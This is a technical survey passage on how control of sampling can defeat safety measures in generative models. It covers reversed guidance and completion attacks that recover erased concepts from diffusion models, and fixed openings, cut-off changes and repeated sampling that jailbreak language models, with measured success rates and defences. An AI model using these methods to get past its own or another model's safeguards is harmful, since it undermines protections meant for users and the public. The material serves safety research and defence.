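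*Reflected Flow Matching* (2024) describes the same thing in probabilities. Guidance is meant to produce pictures x with a density proportional to q(x) · q(prompt | x)^w, where q(x) is the density without a prompt and q(prompt | x) measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Suppose 1% of unprompted pictures show a church, and q(prompt | x) for the prompt "a church" is 0.9 for those pictures and 0.1 for all others. Raising w by 1 then multiplies the odds of a church by 9. The share of churches is 0.1% at w = −1, 1% at w = 0, 8% at w = 1, 45% at w = 2 and over 99.99% at w = 7.5. Real networks follow this only roughly. Ho and Salimans point out that there is generally no classifier whose guidance matches the combined predictions exactly.

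Raising the guidance strength w doesn't make a model draw things it never learned. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained a model to draw shapes of a requested size, then requested sizes outside the training range at guidance strengths from 1 to 100. Strengths up to 4 extended the range by only two sizes. At strengths of 10 and above, accuracy on the unfamiliar sizes stayed below 10%.

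An attacker who can set a different w at each step has finer control. *Set You Straight* (2025) reports that reversing the direction of guidance in the middle and late steps changes a picture's details but keeps its overall structure, and uses this effect to remove unwanted concepts.

### When the safety is in the conditional prediction

In this notation, ESD's training target for the forbidden prompt is u − η · (c − u), where η sets the strength of the edit and u and c are the original network's predictions. Suppose the edit succeeds perfectly and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged. The sampler then computes

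guided prediction = u − w · η · (c − u)

With η = 1, the edit has the same effect as changing the sign of w. At the usual strength of w = 7.5, the edited model steers away from the concept as strongly as the original steers towards it. At w = −7.5, it makes the same predictions as the original does at 7.5, so an attacker who can set w freely could undo this ideal edit completely.

In a real edit, training usually changes u as well, because the same network computes both predictions, and the edited network matches its target only approximately. Other edits cannot be reversed by changing w. If UCE maps a concept to the empty prompt, the conditional and unconditional predictions for that concept are equal, so w has no effect. The unconditional prediction may still contain the concept, though. Weng and colleagues used an empty prompt, which has the same effect as setting w to 0, and recovered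 erased objects from inverted noise in more than 90% of pictures.

*Obliviate* (2026), which erases concepts from image models that generate one token at a time, found that a stronger edit (a larger η) generally suppressed the concept more but could sharply reduce image quality.

A service can refuse negative values of w, but it also has to control the second prompt, because swapping the two prompts has the same effect as replacing w with 1 − w. Some newer models don't use this formula. Ziv and Sharif (2026) explain in *Haste Makes Waste?* that FLUX Dev takes the guidance strength as an input to the network and runs once per step, while few-step models such as SD3.5 Turbo have a fixed amount of guidance trained into their weights. Someone who runs such a model can still compute predictions with and without the prompt and combine them. But Ziv and Sharif found that the difference between the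 two predictions was larger in few-step models than in the slower model and pointed in another direction, so it would probably give less precise control.

### Guidance without a limit

Guidance can also come from outside the network. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier scores the unfinished picture, and the sampler adds a vector that raises the score. An attacker with full control of this vector could add y − y₀ at the last step, where y₀ is the latent the step would otherwise produce and y is the latent the attacker wants. This reaches every latent from every starting state, so the model is controllable on the set of all latents. The same would be true of a network with random weights, so the result gives no information about the model.

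The question becomes meaningful again if the added vector is limited to length B. An attacker who can add it only at the last step can reach exactly the latents within distance B of y₀, which depends on the weights. B has to be small compared with the length of an ordinary latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that length is about 128, so no two ordinary latents are much more than 256 apart, and a limit of 256 would exclude almost none of them.

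Small pushes at every step can add up. In a flow model, suppose the attacker adds at most B to the velocity at each step, and let L again be the velocity's Lipschitz constant. Adding up the errors over all the steps shows that the final latent lies within

B · (e^L − 1) / L

of the one the model would have produced. This is 1.7 · B for L = 1 and about 29 · B for L = 5, so a network that reacts sharply to small changes gives the attacker more leverage. Ziv and Sharif estimated this sensitivity by adding small random perturbations to latents. SD3.5 Turbo was typically 1.8 times as sensitive as SD3.5 Large, and FLUX Schnell 4.8 times as sensitive as FLUX Dev. Random perturbations rarely find the worst direction, so such estimates are lower bounds on L and can't support a guarantee.

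The limit also has to apply to an attacker who doesn't choose the initial noise, because an attacker who chooses it can reach every latent even with B = 0 where the surjectivity theorem holds.

One can also restrict the direction of the push instead of its length. Ordinary guidance, with w between 0 and 10 for example, adds only multiples of c − u, which the network computes, so its effect always depends on the weights.

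### The number of steps

A sampler with fewer steps follows each prediction for longer before computing a new one, so it can reach a different output. With the one-dimensional velocity −2 · tanh(x) again and a start at x = 2, one step leads to 0.07, four steps lead to 0.38, and the continuous motion ends at 0.47. If only outputs below 0.1 were harmful, this starting point would produce a harmful output with one step but not with four.

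Ziv and Sharif call the step count a "hidden safety knob". They ran 1,000 explicit prompts through two flow-matching models and two edited versions, first at the default step count and then at 16 steps. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity.

| Model | Default steps | Default | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.6% | 28.1% |
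| SD3.5 Large, edited with ESD | 28 | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| FLUX Dev, edited with EraseAnything | 50 | 8.2% | 10.0% |

The rate rose in all four cases, but only slightly in most. Repeated sampling is a much stronger control. With the edited FLUX Dev at its default 50 steps, the chance of getting at least one picture with nudity rose from 8.2% with one sample to 25.5% with five.

The direction of the effect also varies. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) reports that its attack on erased models succeeded more often as the number of steps rose from 10 to 50, and that the choice among three samplers made little difference.

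Models trained to work in a few steps are a separate case because their weights differ. Ziv and Sharif found that after an ESD edit, 15.0% of pictures from the four-step SD3.5 Turbo contained nudity, against 8.2% for SD3.5 Large. EraseAnything lowered Turbo's rate only from 32.3% to 29.9%. An erasure method they designed for few-step models lowered the rate on FLUX Schnell to 4.6%, while the earlier methods they tested left it at 16.1% or higher. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from using edits designed for models that take more steps.

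### Added noise and a later start

Adding fresh noise during sampling moves the latent off the path it would otherwise have followed. A network edited to remove a concept may have learned to avoid it along the usual paths but respond differently elsewhere. Each addition of noise creates another chance that the latent will reach a region the edit doesn't cover.

The ordinary formula limits how much noise a step can add. In the earlier example, where a step took a from 0.5 to 0.8, an eta above about 1.15 would add more fresh noise than the new state should contain in total. A modified sampler can exceed this limit, but the network then receives noisier latents than it was trained to handle at that step, and too much noise spoils the picture.

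An attacker can also skip the early sampling steps by mixing an existing picture with noise, using the formula from training, and letting the sampler continue from there. A later starting point preserves more of the picture and leaves less for the network to generate. Ordinary image-to-image tools work this way, and many let the user choose the starting point.

### Inpainting and completion

Inpainting fills in a missing part of an image. In one common version, the sampler overwrites the known part of the latent at every step with a copy of the original, noised to match that step, and the network generates only the missing part. Other versions give the network the masked image as an extra input. In either case, the network has to generate something that fits the surroundings, which can indicate the concept even when the prompt does not.

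In completion, the original model performs the first steps and the erased model finishes the picture. This is an ordinary test of the erased model if the original performs none of the 50 steps, and the erased model contributes nothing if the original performs all 50. Results in between depend on how early the picture takes shape.

The outline of a large object takes shape early in sampling. With Stable Diffusion 1.4's usual schedule, a is still only about 0.04 after 10 of 50 steps, so about 96% of the latent's variance is noise. But the outline's energy is concentrated in the lowest frequencies, which hold only a small share of the noise, so the outline can stand out long before any details do.

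### Seven erasure methods under several tests

Lu and colleagues applied these controls to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited in seven different ways, to find out which edits had only steered the model away from a concept and which had made the concept itself unlikely. They tested ten kinds of object and three artists' styles, and generated more than 100,000 pictures.

Of the two ESD edits, ESD-x changes the layers that connect the image to the prompt, and ESD-u changes the others. UCE calculates new weights for the prompt layers with a formula, and RECE repeats a similar calculation against prompt vectors that bring the concept back. STEREO searches for prompts that recover the concept and trains against them. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training to make the model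 worse at generating the concept.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the intended subject. In the first three result columns, a low number means the concept remained absent from the images. In the last column, a high number means the model could still generate other subjects.

| Edit | Ordinary prompts | Added noise | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
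| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| None (original model) | – | – | 78.0% | – |

With ordinary prompts, all seven edits appear to remove the concept, but their results differ when an attacker controls the sampler. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD mostly redirect the model, and the concept returns once the sampler has moved the latent past the point where the edit takes effect. No single test would have been enough, because STEREO resisted added noise almost completely, yet the concept still appeared in a fifth of the completions.

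The noise results need some caution because Lu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of noise settings for each prompt and kept the picture that best matched the prompt according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. If 24 ordinary pictures from ESD-x each had an independent 3.6% chance of showing the concept, at least one would show it 59% of the time, which is more than the 30.7% in the table. Real attempts with the same prompt aren't independent, but a comparison with the best of 24 ordinary seeds would have shown how much the extra noise adds. Lu and colleagues also report 20.4% for ESD-x with the standard DDPM sampler, so more than half of the rise required no unusual setting.

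The proof sketch offered in support of the noise test assumes that a deterministic sampler never reaches the erased concept and concludes that a random one sometimes does. The assumption is too strong. Even a deterministic sampler starts from random noise, and the concept appeared at low but mostly nonzero rates with ordinary prompts. Added noise changes how often the concept appears, but it doesn't necessarily make any new output possible.

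The inpainting results are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of each picture, about 19% of its area, and had the edited models fill it. The classifier detected the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, against 78% for the original model. Since the other 81% of the picture was still visible, the classifier may often have detected the concept there rather than in the filled square. Their CLIP scores cover only the filled square and distinguish the edited models more clearly. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7.

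Lu and colleagues also tried classifier guidance, using a classifier trained to recognise the erased concept in noisy latents. An online summary of their conference paper gives recovery rates of 47.8% for ESD-x, 45.6% for UCE and 5.8% for STEREO. Combining guidance with added noise raised the rates to 73.3%, 75.6% and 20.3%. The classifier's gradients steer sampling towards the concept, so the outcome depends less on the edited weights as guidance gets stronger.

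### What completion shows

An attacker who runs the first ten steps with the original model already has a model that can draw the concept, and could let it finish the image. As an attack, completion makes sense only against a service that accepts unfinished latents and offers something the attacker wants, such as better image quality. It is more useful for examining the edited weights.

Even then, a recovered church doesn't prove that the edited model retained the concept of a church. The outline came from the original model, and any competent image model might turn a church-shaped outline into a church. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their test, which injects activations from the original model.

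The outline alone isn't enough to make a model complete the picture. All seven edited models received the same kind of half-formed picture, yet their completion rates ranged from 3.2% to 62.1%. Part of this gap reflects general damage, since a model that draws everything badly will also complete churches badly. General damage probably doesn't explain all of it, because STEREO's score on unrelated concepts was 70% of UCE's, but its completion score was only 34% of UCE's. A cleaner test would give the same latents to a model that had never seen the concept in training. If that model completed the church just as often, the edited models' completions would be little evidence of what the edit had left behind.

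### The cost to other concepts

The four edits that kept the score on unrelated concepts above 70% all allowed completion in more than a third of cases. The three that resisted completion best lowered that score to about 60% or less. Seven edits are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the distinction between avoidance and destruction, since an edit that makes the images themselves unlikely also affects images that resemble them.

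Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, found a similar trade-off when they erased nudity. A search for adversarial prompts succeeded against STEREO in 8% of cases and against ESD and UCE in 92%. But STEREO scored 139 for how far ordinary pictures drifted from the original model's, where lower is better, compared with 14 for ESD and 4 for UCE. Strong resistance to one attack doesn't always require heavy damage, though. The DUO method scored 6 for drift and held a second attack to a 1% success rate, but the prompt search succeeded against it in 47% of cases.

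Lu and colleagues note that the objects and painting styles they studied may not represent actions, relationships or abstract ideas such as violence, and that future edits may fit neither of their two categories. They also note that it is unclear what an ideal edit should do, for example whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's. Until that is settled, one can't say how much of the loss on related concepts counts as damage.

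### Newer image and video models

The same tension appears in early results on FLUX. Chatthee and colleagues erased three concepts (Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse), then measured how often the erased concept was still detected and how much other pictures drifted. ESD left no detectable trace but scored 1,512 for drift. UCE scored 268 but left the concept detectable in 33% of pictures. Their own method scored 240 with 1% detection, so much of ESD's damage on this model seems avoidable. These tests used ordinary prompts, on which all the edits in Lu and colleagues' study looked good.

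Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, tried to recover erased concepts from three video models, including the flow-based Wan2.2, with protections that acted on the prompt, the activations or the weights. They kept the weights frozen and replaced the concept's name with a vector optimised to bring the concept back. Some of the concept was recoverable under every protection, though edits to the weights resisted best. In some videos the concept was absent from the early frames but gradually reappeared later, so checking only the opening frames would miss it.

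Xie and colleagues trained the vector on clips from the unedited model, so the vector may have carried some information about the concept. Their claim that whatever they recovered must have come from the frozen weights is therefore too strong. Their attacker controls the input to the text side of the model and doesn't change the sampler, so the results don't show how these video models respond to changes in guidance or schedule.

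Some recent protections for flow and video models depend on the sampler. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) corrects the predicted velocity during generation, without training. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CleanVideo* that their protection withstands attempts to recover a concept "when the protected pipeline remains intact", but an attacker who writes the sampler doesn't have to keep it intact.

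## Control of decoding in language models

An attacker can search through the continuous noise that an image model starts from. A language model starts from a prompt instead, so the attacker controls sampling mostly through the decoding rule, which determines which tokens the sampler may draw at each step and how often it draws them.

### Which replies are possible

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every reply is possible unless the sampler excludes low-probability tokens. But a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which can be extremely small. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and every token's logit is always within 40 of the highest. Each token then has a probability of at least e^−40 / 65,536, or about 6 × 10^−23, and every reply of 200 tokens has a probability of at least 10^−4,438. In practice, random sampling would never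 produce the least likely replies. Rounding can also turn a tiny probability into zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a token's logit is more than about 100 below the highest.

Except through rounding, training can't give any reply zero probability, but sampling cut-offs can. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude a whole reply, however long, if even one of its tokens misses the cut-off at its position. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible reply per prompt. A length limit excludes all longer replies but gives little protection, because a harmful reply can be short and a user can often ask the model to continue.

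### Tokens that can never rank first

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector, a list of d numbers, by a matrix with one row per token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the logits can't all vary independently, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. In the earlier example with the token vectors −1, 0 and 1, the middle token could never beat both of the others. More generally, a token can never rank first if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors (the smallest convex shape that contains them) and the model adds no separate constant to each logit. Greedy decoding never produces such a token, whatever the prompt, but random sampling can. In the example, the middle token's probability reaches one third.

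Tokens that can never be the model's most probable output, whatever the input, are rare in practice. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 public models with an exact method. They found no such tokens in the seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some in 13 of the 143 translation models. Most were stray characters or odd fragments, and only two were word stems. For a model with random weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, they expect none once the hidden dimension exceeds about 30. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

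The bottleneck restricts complete rankings much more severely. Pythia 70M, a small language model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a final vector of 512 numbers. The tokens can be ordered in more than 10^214,000 ways, but a standard bound limits the model to about 10^4,800 of them. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) took 100 full rankings from this model and found that it could no longer produce any of them after one more training step.

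An attacker cares about the most likely tokens, whose probabilities are much less constrained. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that if the designer can choose the weights, a final vector of two numbers is enough to give the top token the right probability, however large the vocabulary. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The bottleneck therefore rules out almost nothing an attacker would want, but none of these results guarantees that some prompt leads to the required final vector.

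### What each setting changes

| Control | Which replies are possible | How probable they are |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (above 0) | all of them, if there is no cut-off | more even or more concentrated |
| Top-k | those that use one of k tokens at every step | the surviving tokens share the removed probability |
| Top-p | those that avoid unlikely tokens, with few choices where the model is confident | the same |
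| Repeated sampling | no change | each possible reply is more likely to appear at least once |
| Fixed opening | only those with the chosen opening, even one that a cut-off would exclude | the opening no longer has to appear by chance |
| Restricted format | only those that fit the format | the remaining replies share the removed probability |

Samplers usually apply temperature before the top-k or top-p cut-off. Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones, but it spreads the probability more evenly, so top-p may keep more. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, top-p at 0.9 kept two tokens at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of those two tokens add up to 0.81, so top-p keeps all three. An attacker who can set only the temperature can therefore add replies to the support of a top-p sampler.

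Developers have good reasons to restrict a model's output format, such as making the output readable by another program, but a format may leave no room for a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, gives a harmless answer 0.09% of the time and a harmful one 0.01% of the time. If the format excludes only the refusals, the harmful share rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Real software excludes individual tokens rather than whole replies, so the share will differ. Developers can avoid the problem by letting the model decline in every format.

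### Repeated sampling

If a harmful reply has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gives a particular reply with probability 1/10,000 per draw, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% after 1,000 draws, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. A test of a few hundred draws would probably miss the reply, while a service with millions of users would produce it regularly.

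Different questions carry different risks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a question produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. For questions with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and one reply to each, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if every pᵢ is low. Often a few questions account for most of the risk, so a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of the worst question in a larger collection. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. They find that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, and fit that law to the ten riskiest questions in the test.

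For example, suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 100,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 11.5, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the negative logarithm by about 0.83. If this trend continues, the highest elicitation probability would be about 1 in 3,000 among 100,000 questions and 1 in 800 among a million.

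The forecasting method was tested on two Claude models and their base models, which had not had safety training, using 100,000 machine-written questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of the combined risk over all questions were typically off by a factor of about 20, even when they started from 1,000 questions. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to certify a low risk.

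The method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the model's replies breaks this assumption. A forecast also holds only for the decoding settings used in the test, because a different temperature or cut-off changes the elicitation probabilities.

### The jailbreak oracle

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask directly what a sampler can produce from a given prompt. A jailbreak is a reply that gets past a model's safety training. Their "jailbreak oracle problem" takes a model, a prompt, a decoding rule, a judge that labels replies as harmful or not, and a threshold τ. It then asks whether there is a reply r such that

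P(r) ≥ τ(length of r), and the judge labels r harmful

Any long reply is improbable, so the threshold depends on length. For a reply of n tokens, it is ε times the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary reply. The main experiments use ε = 1/10,000, which Lin and colleagues say corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 replies. That description is misleading. If each token of an ordinary reply has a probability of about 0.5, a 50-token reply has a probability of about 10^−15, and the threshold is about 10^−19. The true chance of a harmful reply is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful wordings, which the search doesn't calculate.

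The program Boa first draws ten ordinary replies. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible replies, in which each branch adds a token. It drops branches that fall below the threshold and uses a second model's scores of unfinished replies to decide which of the rest to extend first. It stops when it finds a harmful reply, runs out of branches or has spent ten minutes on the prompt. Only running out of branches shows that the judge would rate no reply above the threshold as harmful.

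Lin and colleagues ran Boa on 128 harmful requests with each model's default decoding settings and compared it with ordinary repeated sampling that processed the same number of tokens.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful reply, Boa | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 21.1% | 14.1% |
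| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 7.0% | 3.9% |

Boa's failure to find a harmful reply to a prompt is weak evidence of safety, because many searches ran out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, Boa found a harmful reply to 31 prompts, timed out on 89, and ran out of branches to search on only 8. For the 70B version, it ran out of branches on 58. Lowering the likelihood threshold ε also uncovered more harmful replies. On the 8B model, Boa's success rate rose from 12.5% at ε = 1, where a harmful reply must be at least as likely as an ordinary one, to 31.3% at ε = 10^−8.

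The choice of judge adds uncertainty. In a development test on Llama 2, the rate ranged from 35% to 70% depending on the judge, and Lin and colleagues chose the judge that gave the highest rate. Choosing this way is risky if the same judge also decides what counts as harmful, because false alarms also raise the rate.

### Top-k and top-p

The decoding rule made a much larger difference than most changes of model. With Llama 3.1 8B's default setting, top-p at 0.9, Boa found harmful replies to 24% of the prompts. With top-k at 5, 10 or 20, it found them for more than 90%. Thirty of the 128 prompts produced no harmful reply under the default setting but produced one under every alternative that Lin and colleagues tried.

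Tests with top-k and top-p sampling measure different things. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.96 and four other words have 0.01 each. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the refusal word, so every reply begins with it, however often the attacker tries. Top-k at 5 keeps all five words, so 1 reply in 25 begins differently. If more training raises the refusal word to 0.9999, top-k still keeps five words, but only 1 reply in 10,000 begins differently. A top-p test shows how strongly training has concentrated probability on refusing. A top-k test can also sample alternatives that training has made improbable but hasn't removed.

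The gap between 24% and 90% probably overstates the change in everyday risk. Boa searches for replies that an ordinary user might never see, and its threshold depends on the decoding rule. Top-k leaves more choices where the model is confident, which can make an ordinary reply less probable and so lower the threshold for a harmful one. The comparison matters less for an attacker who can pick tokens, because neither cut-off restricts them.

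Training can still make harmful replies rare under top-k sampling. Lin and colleagues tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's activations and teach it to behave safely anyway. Boa found no harmful replies under the default settings and, with top-k at 5, found them for only 2.3% of prompts. The alternative tokens were still available, but they rarely led to harmful text within the search.

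Tests of adversarial prompts can also miss harmful replies, because they often use greedy decoding and so check only one reply per prompt. For one set of such prompts on Qwen 3, greedy decoding gave a harmful reply to 13% of the prompts, while Boa found one for 47%.

### Safety in the first few tokens

A different first word matters so much because safety training changes a model mainly at the start of its replies, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers measured, token by token, how much a safety-trained model's predictions differed from its base model's on harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment.

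A base model can look safe if its replies are forced to start with a refusal. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore do well on safety tests even if safety training has changed little more than the first few words of its replies.

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a compliant opening appears once in a million replies, and the model then continues harmfully half the time. Ordinary sampling produces a harmful reply about once in two million attempts, while an attacker who can fix the opening gets one about half the time. Some large providers no longer let users fix the opening, but anyone who runs a model themselves can do it.

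Qi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat by fixing the first words of its reply to match those of a harmful answer. They also varied the temperature, top-k and top-p without fixing any words. They then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and turns into a refusal. To preserve the model's other abilities, they included ordinary requests in the training.

| What the attacker controls | Harmful replies before | After the extra training |
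|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the reply | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Decoding settings, first benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding settings, second benchmark | 84.3% | 1.0% |

A small change to the weights thus greatly reduced the effect of both controls, with little harm to ordinary answers. Harmful continuations became less likely but remained possible, and an attacker can combine these controls with repeated sampling. If the 4.5% rate applied independently to each attempt with a 40-token opening, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed would be about 90%. Successful attacks tend to cluster on particular requests, so the true figure is probably lower.

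In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the shallowness arises because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to correct at later positions. Their proof assumes that the base model predicts these later tokens with near certainty. In their measurements on two Llama models, the average probability was only around 0.5, where the proof's bound is too loose to be useful. This mechanism may still explain part of the shallowness, since later tokens were clearly easier to predict than the first ones.

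Lyu and colleagues also argue that deeper refusals alone aren't enough, because a short harmful passage placed in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, even after many safe tokens. An attacker who can write at any position therefore has more power than one who controls only the opening. The researchers propose training models to recover from such passages wherever they occur.

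Other researchers have tried to extend safety further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did at positions 20 to 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The serving code can read these signs by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn, but an attacker who writes that code can omit the check.

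The figures from Qi and colleagues come from Llama 2, an old model by 2026 standards, but the problem persists. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current language models as shallow. The *ShallowDefend* method makes the model assess the request before an explicit decision token, which spreads the effect of training over more of the reply.

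### Models that fill in blanks

An attacker who controls which positions are already filled in a masked diffusion language model can weaken its refusals, because the model fits the text in each blank position to the words on both sides. In 2026, two groups published defences that act during sampling and leave the weights unchanged.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found that harmful tokens tend to stay once the sampler has placed them. In successful attacks on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, their detector still classified 80% of the risky tokens as risky 32 steps later. Their defence pushes the model's activations towards refusal. If a classifier detects harm in the first block of text, it also blanks that block and part of the prompt, and the model fills them in again.

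The defence reduced the average success rate of three kinds of attack on LLaDA from 41.4% to 22.7% on one benchmark. Most of the reduction came from attacks that any language model might face. The success rate of the attack designed for diffusion models fell only from 85.5% to 63.4%, and on two other benchmarks it was still 64.1% and 70.1%. On Dream, another model, the defence had almost no effect on this attack, which succeeded 35.8% of the time before and 36.0% after on the first benchmark.

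In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) use activations to find risky positions and lower the probability of unsafe tokens there. When the untuned LLaDA model continued toxic text, their method reduced unsafe outputs from 38.6% to 29.4%. Drawing eight ordinary continuations and keeping the one with the best safety score reduced them to 19.0%, but took eight times as many runs of the network. The diffusion-specific attack on Dream's chat version succeeded 82.0% of the time without the defence and 77.7% with it according to one judge, and 80.7% and 81.7% according to another. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues describe the protection against this attack as limited.

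The two judges disagreed far more about an older defence, DiffuGuard. The first judge found that it cut the attack's success on Dream from 82.0% to 33.3%, but the second still rated 84.0% of the replies unsafe. The replies also became much less fluent, as their perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model) rose from 11 to 537. The first judge may have counted broken text as a failed attack.

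Some newer diffusion models can revise any token at any step, so they can replace a harmful word after generating it. On one of them, UDLM, the method by Yusuf and colleagues lowered unsafe continuations from 68.5% to 45.9%. On another, Duo, a simpler version that adjusts every position produced fewer unsafe continuations than the version that adjusts only selected positions. The researchers tested these models only on continuing toxic text, so it remains unclear whether being able to revise tokens helps against an attacker who keeps resetting chosen positions.

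## Whether the harmful content comes from the model or from the attacker

The identity function, f(x) = x, is surjective, so an attacker can make it produce any harmful text or picture. But nobody would call it dangerous, because an attacker can only get a poison recipe out of it by typing that recipe in. A measure of harm therefore has to consider how much of the output the attacker already had, as well as whether the model can produce it.

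Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, discuss the identity function themselves. They reply that developers give safety training to models that are already highly capable, so one can assume the capability and ask only whether an attacker can elicit the harmful output. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a capable model may still just copy a particular input. Their theorem on normalised residual blocks also holds for all weights, including random, untrained ones, so it can't be evidence that training stored anything harmful in the weights.

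### News that GPT-2 could not have learned

Jiang and Haghtalab's experiment on GPT-2, a model from 2019, illustrates the point. They found input vectors for 45 texts: 20 sentences from 2025 New York Times articles, each 7 to 37 words long, and 25 strings of random words. The search took about ten seconds per token.

GPT-2 can't have learned those sentences from its training data. Training on English text might have made them a little easier to produce, but it can't have helped with the random strings. The information that distinguished each text from all the others must have come from the input.

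The attacker's input was large enough to encode the entire output. The attacker sets one vector for each output token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a vector has 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 32-bit precision. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Picking one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 16 bits, so each vector could hold more than 1,500 times the information needed to identify its token.

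Whether content comes from the model or the attacker matters in copyright disputes, where people cite a model's output as evidence that its developer trained on a protected text. Jiang and Haghtalab warn against inferring this from outputs alone, especially when the inputs are unusual. The same caution applies to claims that a model "contains" something harmful.

### How many bits the attacker has to add

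A similar count can be made for images. A strongly compressed but recognisable photograph of 512 by 512 pixels takes roughly 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. The initial noise of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, or 524,288 bits at 32-bit precision, which is enough to store several such photographs. The longest prompt the model reads is 75 tokens, or about 1,170 bits. A prompt can describe a church, but the position of every window has to come from another source.

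These figures are capacities, and an attack may need far less. If a model produces some class of outputs with probability p when nobody interferes, picking out a random draw that falls in the class takes

−log₂ p bits

The model edited with ESD still drew nudity in 7% of pictures with new seeds. Selecting one of those seeds adds about 4 bits of information, which is too little to describe a body, so the weights and the prompt must have supplied nearly everything in those pictures. An attacker who tries a million seeds and keeps the best picture adds only about 20 bits. Inversion puts far more information into the noise, most of it to specify the one picture it aims for.

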